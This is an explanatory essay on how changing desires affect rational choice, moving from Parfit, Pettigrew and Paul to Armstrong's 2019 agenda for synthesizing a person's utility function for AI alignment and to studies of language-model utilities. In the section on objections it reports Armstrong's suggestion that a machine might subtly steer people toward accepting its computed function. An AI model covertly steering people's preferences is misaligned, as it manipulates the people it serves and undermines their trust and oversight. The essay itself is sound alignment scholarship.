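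Some desires lapse. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only on the condition that I still feel like it then. Philosophers disagree about other past desires. Some have argued from what dementia patients used to want that it would be best for them to die. Hawkins considers three versions of this argument in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* and rejects them all.

Changes in ideals raise the opposite problem. In an example of Nagel's, a young man values risk and spontaneity but expects that in twenty years he will value security and status. Under the Self-interest Theory, he should give both sets of values equal weight, even if he thinks the later ones worthless. Parfit considers this clearly irrational.

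A defender could reply that being the same person matters. If Mara goes to the dentist today, she is the one who avoids toothache next week, whereas someone who sacrifices something for a stranger gets nothing back. This is a good reply for toothache, though Parfit argues later in the book that the unity of a person's life is less deep than most people believe. It helps little with the young man, who doesn't regard his future respectability as compensation for anything.

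Parfit's argument doesn't make imprudence rational, however. He allows that the Present-aim Theory could require everyone to care equally about all parts of their lives, as long as it doesn't require this to be their dominant concern. So Mara may be irrational if she ignores her old age, but not because she refuses to put her own interests first.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew accepts that people's values change and asks how they should then make decisions. Pettigrew suggests that a person should treat himself as a collective, made up of different selves at different times. On his proposal, the utility of an outcome is a weighted average of how much these selves value it:

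u = *a* × past utility + *b* × present utility + *c* × future utility,

where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1.

In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her at first. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more. Pettigrew gives the jobs these utilities, where the last column is how much she would value each job after taking it:

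| Job | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If all three selves count equally, police work has a utility of 16/3, or about 5.3, and she should join the police. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self a weight of *b*, police work has a utility of

3*b* + 10(1 − *b*) = 10 − 7*b*.

This is more than 5 when *b* is less than 5/7. So she should join the police unless her present self counts at least two and a half times as much as her future self. At exactly that ratio, she may choose either.

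The calculation requires all three selves' utilities to be on one scale, which raises the same difficulties as comparing the book with the climbing. The result can also depend on how finely one describes the options. Pettigrew illustrates this with two friends, Maura and Noni, who can stay at home, which they both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would value a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and is 75 per cent confident that it is a biography. Noni's utilities are the other way round, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is a drama. Each of them expects

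0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

from the film, so on average they favour going. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, and they should stay at home. The same can happen to one person's selves at different times. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. This seems sensible, though few people could list everything they will ever care about.

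Pettigrew also has to say where the weights come from. He thinks a person may give weight to past selves who made sacrifices, and sometimes must. In his example, Blandine spent years practising and studying to become a musician. Now she wants to study physics, and she has a university place partly because of that work. He compares her to Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take this into account after her grandmother's death.

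The cases differ because Blandine changed her mind and the grandmother never did. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's past selves did not change their minds either, because they ceased to exist while still holding their values. This convinces only someone who already thinks of Blandine as a series of selves. If she is one person who has lost interest in music, she can release herself from her old ambition, as Mara can release herself from an end.

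### Choices that change what a person wants

Aneri has a fair idea of how her values would change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that people face without knowing this. A person who has never had a child may be unable to know what being a parent would be like, and becoming one may change what she cares about. So she can't assign the outcome a utility by imagining it, or assume that her present preferences will last. Paul suggests that she might instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

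Asking whether the agent will be glad afterwards doesn't help much. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar concern about nudges, which are attempts to influence people's choices without forcing them. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed her values.

Parfit considers a milder case, in which he can spend the evening reading *King Lear* or go to a party, and will be glad of whichever he chooses. If he would be only mildly glad he went to the party but very glad he read the play, he thinks reading the play would give him the better evening. On this view, Mara should judge each option by the preferences she would have if she chose it. She might be quite glad she had spent the year in town, but even gladder if she had spent it in the village, because by the end of a year there she would have stopped worrying about her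 father.

Heathwood tests this view with a more extreme offer. A billionaire will move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with new friends and a new career that you don't want, and you may never see your family again. You will also get a drug that gradually makes you want all this and stop missing your old life. You will end up with far more of what you want than if you had stayed. Heathwood agrees that the new life would be better for you, but he would still refuse it, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational. Someone whose master end was overall satisfaction would have to take the offer.

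Pettigrew's rule would let Mara refuse the offer if she gave her present self enough weight. But suppose the billionaire can make the drug as strong as he likes, so that there is no limit to how much she would value her new life. Then, unless she gives her future self no weight at all, some dose would make it right under the rule for her to accept.

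## Armstrong's proposal for building a utility function from a person's preferences

Writing down Mara's utility function would require deciding which of her desires to include, how to correct them and how much each should count. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for constructing such a function for a real person. He wanted to give an artificial intelligence a safe goal. A powerful machine that pursued only some of what people want could do great damage to the rest, so he looked for a way to combine all of a person's preferences into one function.

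### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine cannot infer what Mara wants by watching what she does unless it makes further assumptions. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Her policy π specifies what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. A machine that knew π perfectly would still have to work out p and R.

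Suppose Mara moves to town. Perhaps she values the town at 3, the cottage at 2 and the village at 1, and chooses the best. But she would also move to town if she valued them at −3, −2 and −1 and always chose the worst. In general, let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Watching Mara in more situations or asking her questions won't show which description is right, because both fit everything she does, including how she answers. But a machine that accepted the wrong description and tried to get her more of what she wanted would send her to the village.

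When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs makes a program hardly any longer, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the rational Mara to the anti-rational one.

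It may even favour absurd descriptions, such as that Mara wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, or that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever she does. A program for either description needs little more than π itself. A believable description also has to record how strongly each bias affects her in each kind of situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires extra information, but they offer that claim as a conjecture. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

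Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. In a common model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × u(*c*)),

where u(*c*) is its expected utility and β measures how rational the person is. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best option more and more reliably. But reversing the signs of both β and u leaves every probability the same. Researchers exclude the anti-rational Mara by not allowing β to be negative, and her choices could not have told them to do this.

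Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative and point out that people make similar assumptions about each other all the time. If Mara runs for a train and swears when she misses it, everyone on the platform assumes that she wanted to catch it. The theorem shows that their confidence depends on something besides her behaviour, though it gives them no reason to suspect that she wanted to miss the train.

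### Comparisons in a person's head

Armstrong's own normative assumption is that a person's preferences are in the mental models she uses to compare situations. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who would rather see a film with a friend than alone. She imagines the film, herself and the friend, and ignores nearly everything else. Armstrong calls a preference of this kind a partial preference. Mara has one if she pictures two evenings that differ only in whether her father eats alone, and thinks one of them is better.

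Armstrong prefers these comparisons to what people say or do because people can lie about what they want and can fail to get it. Someone who knowingly lies about a preference says something different from what she is picturing. To read the comparisons directly, a machine would have to know what the patterns in her brain represent. Armstrong suggests testing an interpretation of a pattern by using it to make predictions. If a pattern represents rabbits, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that she is about to mention one.

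The earlier ambiguity could return here, since a pattern that we interpret as "better" might mean "worse" in someone who pursues what she thinks worse. Armstrong counts the comparisons as preferences, and openly treats this as a decision. He doesn't claim that brain science will rule out the opposite interpretation.

Nobody has made all the comparisons that a utility function requires, so the machine would also have to consider how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants them short because a long series of questions could create preferences instead of finding them. He would give less weight to answers about very strange situations. The machine would also drop or qualify preferences that depend on factual mistakes, such as Mara's wish to rent the cottage next to the sawmill.

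Armstrong's proposal would then group similar preferences and extend them to new cases. He describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only the last really hard to deal with. For example, suppose voters elect a leader who begins to act like a dictator. Citizens may see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as a bad result of democracy, which they should put up with until the next election. They may have no preference about such a case until they decide which it resembles more, and that decision can depend on what they hear first.

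### Weighting and combining

Before adding preferences together, the machine has to put them on one scale. The method Armstrong was using in 2019 gives the best possible outcome for each preference a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0, so

new score = (old score − average) / (best − average).

Applied to Mara's original scores, with equal weights, this gives

| Place | Book | Father | Climbing | Total |
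|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 1 | −0.93 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Town | 0 | 1 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| Village | −1 | −0.07 | 1 | −0.07 |

The town wins, but if Mara's list also includes two oil rig jobs like the one she was offered before, the averages fall and the village beats the town by 1.01 to 1.00. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had not found a method with all the formal properties one would want, though he thought several were acceptable.

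The machine then weights each preference by how strongly the person feels about it. With Mara's earlier ratings of 5 for the book, 4 for her father and 6 for climbing, the village comes first. At this point her preferences about her own preferences can change the weights. If she wishes she cared less about climbing, the result depends on how much the machine reduces its weight:

| Weight of climbing | Winner |
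|---|---|
| 6 | village |
| 5 | cottage |
| 3 | town |

In Armstrong's proposal, a higher-order preference doesn't automatically override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person.

Armstrong treats preferences about what kind of person to be differently from other preferences, because he thinks they are more fragile. Suppose Mara wants to be both a serious writer and a loyal daughter. One possible year would score 10 for writer and 1 for daughter, and another would score 5 for both. Adding the scores favours the first year by 11 to 10, although she would hardly be a loyal daughter that year. Armstrong suggests using something close to the lowest score instead, which favours the second year.

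All these rules are defaults. Someone who thinks that long-term plans should count for more than passing cravings can give those plans more weight, and a philosopher might do the same for simple principles. But Armstrong allows such changes only if the procedure still reaches a result. Preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to ignore all wishes of this kind, could make the procedure loop, and he leaves some of these cases unsolved.

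### A function that someone has to make

Armstrong doesn't think that Mara already has a utility function for the machine to find. Different reasonable choices about questions, scales and weights would produce different functions, and none of them would be the true one. A commenter on the agenda concluded that once the designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesizing a utility function rather than learning one. He in effect accepts Kant's view that nobody can form a definite idea of their total satisfaction, and proposes to make one up as carefully as possible.

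The function would represent one person's preferences at roughly one time without improving them, so a cruel person's function would reflect that cruelty. Armstrong distrusts methods that keep revising someone's preferences until they are perfectly consistent, because a person could become consistent by caring about almost nothing. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and so comes to value insects as much as people. The next version values rocks as much as people, and gets rid of people because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original Armstrong would be horrified.

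He therefore aims for an adequate function, not an ideal one. It should respect the person's actual preferences as far as possible and should not lead to disaster. He says that if a small change in the procedure would produce a disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach. Suppose someone is about equally drawn to maximizing total happiness and to maximizing average happiness. A powerful machine might create very different worlds depending on whether it weighted these aims 50 to 50 or 45 to 55. But because she is only roughly balanced between them, she should find either world acceptable, as long as the machine has also included everything else she cares about.

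Armstrong's scale gives this claim some support. Since no preference can score more than 1, none can add more than its own weight to the total. An outcome that is terrible for one preference can therefore be chosen only if that preference has very little weight. Raising a small weight by a tenth raises the loss by only a tenth. The danger comes from preferences that the machine misses completely. They have no weight, so nothing limits how bad the chosen outcome can be for them.

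Mara could get a function that passes this test and still not know where to live. The village, the cottage and the town would all be tolerable, and each ranks first under some weight she might accept for climbing. Armstrong needs a function that keeps a machine away from terrible outcomes, which is easier than finding which of three decent years would satisfy her most.

### Objections to the agenda

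One commenter doubted that a machine could extend partial preferences as Armstrong describes. The commenter valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and thought this was a philosophical problem that standard machine learning could not solve. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. He said the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the machine works out what a person's concepts refer to, though it is no easier to solve there.

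Another critic asked why anyone should build the function in advance, since a highly intelligent machine would surely know what people want. Armstrong replied that it could know what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but that "what humans want" is undefined until someone adds an assumption. The critic could accept this and still hope that a machine would pick up the usual assumptions from people, as children do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves that possibility open, since it shows only that a machine can't get the assumptions from observation and simplicity alone.

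Others questioned whether the result should be a utility function. Armstrong's main reason for wanting one is stability. He thinks that an agent without a utility function will needlessly lose things it values, and that its preferences will drift until it has one. Like the money-pump argument, this argument is more convincing for preferences with cycles than for those with gaps.

He also says that a utility function can represent almost any preferences. It can give 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any, or make the value of an outcome depend on the order in which the agent received its offers. But the more kinds of behaviour a utility function can represent, the less anyone achieves by insisting that an agent have one.

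Armstrong was especially worried that people would reject the result. If a machine told Mara that it had calculated what she really preferred, she would probably reject the answer, whatever it was, because she doesn't want a machine to settle that for her. This objection is itself one of her preferences, and the procedure can't satisfy it. Armstrong suggested letting people take part in the construction. He also suggested that, if the function were safe enough, the machine might subtly steer people towards accepting it. A commenter answered that people who discovered the steering would trust the machine even less, which seems likely.

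### Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the wider approach of treating human values as preferences, preferences as utilities, and good behaviour by a machine as satisfying them. They argue that using utilities ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. They think that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Mara may be happy to trade rent against floor space but refuse to trade her father's company against pages. Armstrong's procedure would assign a rate of exchange anyway, because it has to produce a result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider partial rankings or several utilities at once, which could leave her father's company and pages without a rate of exchange.

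They also object that preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so preferences cannot guide a machine that helps people with all sorts of things. They think such a machine should follow standards suited to its role, as a good assistant does, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

Armstrong wrote five years earlier, but parts of his agenda work as replies. He restricts each function to a short period so it doesn't have to cover later changes of mind. He might also say that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world will make trade-offs whether or not anyone has approved a rate of exchange, so it is safer to write one down. This is a serious point about such a machine, but it gives Mara no reason to think the rate is correct, and it has less force for an assistant that can ask her and leave the decision to her.

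### What became of the agenda

Armstrong described version 0.9 as a prerelease that he would revise in response to criticism. He gave the approach about a 10 per cent chance of working and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. He later co-founded the company Aligned AI to work on extending concepts from familiar situations to new ones, which is close to the part of the agenda he had considered hardest. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Utility Engineering* that researchers talked less about how to teach machines human values once language models appeared, because many believed that a model trained on enough text would learn shared norms by itself.

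Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have utility functions. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times, varying the order of the options, and fitted an average utility and a spread to each outcome to predict how often a model would choose one over another. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. These preferences may not be entirely stable, since even leading models sometimes always picked the option labelled A, or always B, whichever outcome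 it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and their fit improves when they count it as an even split. Translating the questions, adding typing errors and changing the labels made little difference to the utilities, but they report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

If a utility function fits a model's choices well, those choices are orderly enough for a theorist to predict some of them from others. That is a discovery, since the choices could have been disordered. But a good fit doesn't show that the model's ranking is complete. A model that must answer A or B can't decline to rank two outcomes, so an even split in its answers could mean that it is indifferent or that it has no ranking of the two. Researchers could investigate this with the small-improvement argument, by adding a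 little money to one outcome and checking whether the split changes.

The fit also doesn't show that the model aims at utility, because a model with the opposite utilities that always chose what it valued least would give the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from patterns of activity inside the models, but the same patterns would predict the negatives of those utilities equally well. Their method starts from choices between whole outcomes, so Mara could not use it to make her own choice.
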